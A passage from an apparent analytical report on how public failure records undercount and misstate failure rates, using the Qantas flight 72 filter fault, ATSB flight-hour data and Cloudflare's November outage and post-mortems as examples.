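Records are much less useful for estimating how often failures occur. The Qantas accident is unusual because the ATSB also reports total flight hours. The faulty filter caused a dive on one known flight in more than 28 million flight hours. The certification guidance allowed a failure this serious at most once in 10 million hours, so the observed rate was within the limit, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in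 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion, so the true rate could have been twice the permitted maximum.

Public records also leave out many failures that a system contained without an accident. The type of unit on flight 72 had the same fault three times in 128 million hours of operation, and only one of these failures caused a dive. One of the others involved the same unit on the same aircraft in September 2006. Without the accident, the other two failures might never have appeared in a public report. Someone who counted only accidents would wrongly conclude that the fault always caused a dive.

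Published outage reports probably also underrepresent unsafe acceptances. When Cloudflare's proxy failed, millions of people could see error pages. If the bot model had scored every visitor as human, the websites would have kept working and admitted the bots, and the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even for the actual failure, Cloudflare's post-mortem does not count the real visitors blocked by the old proxy's false scores.

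An operator's own accounts of a failure can also be inconsistent. In its post-mortem on the November failures, Cloudflare reported that most traffic recovered after just over three hours, from 11:20 to 14:30, but in its plan from the following month it put the failure at about two hours and ten minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, confirms that the failures began at about 11:30.
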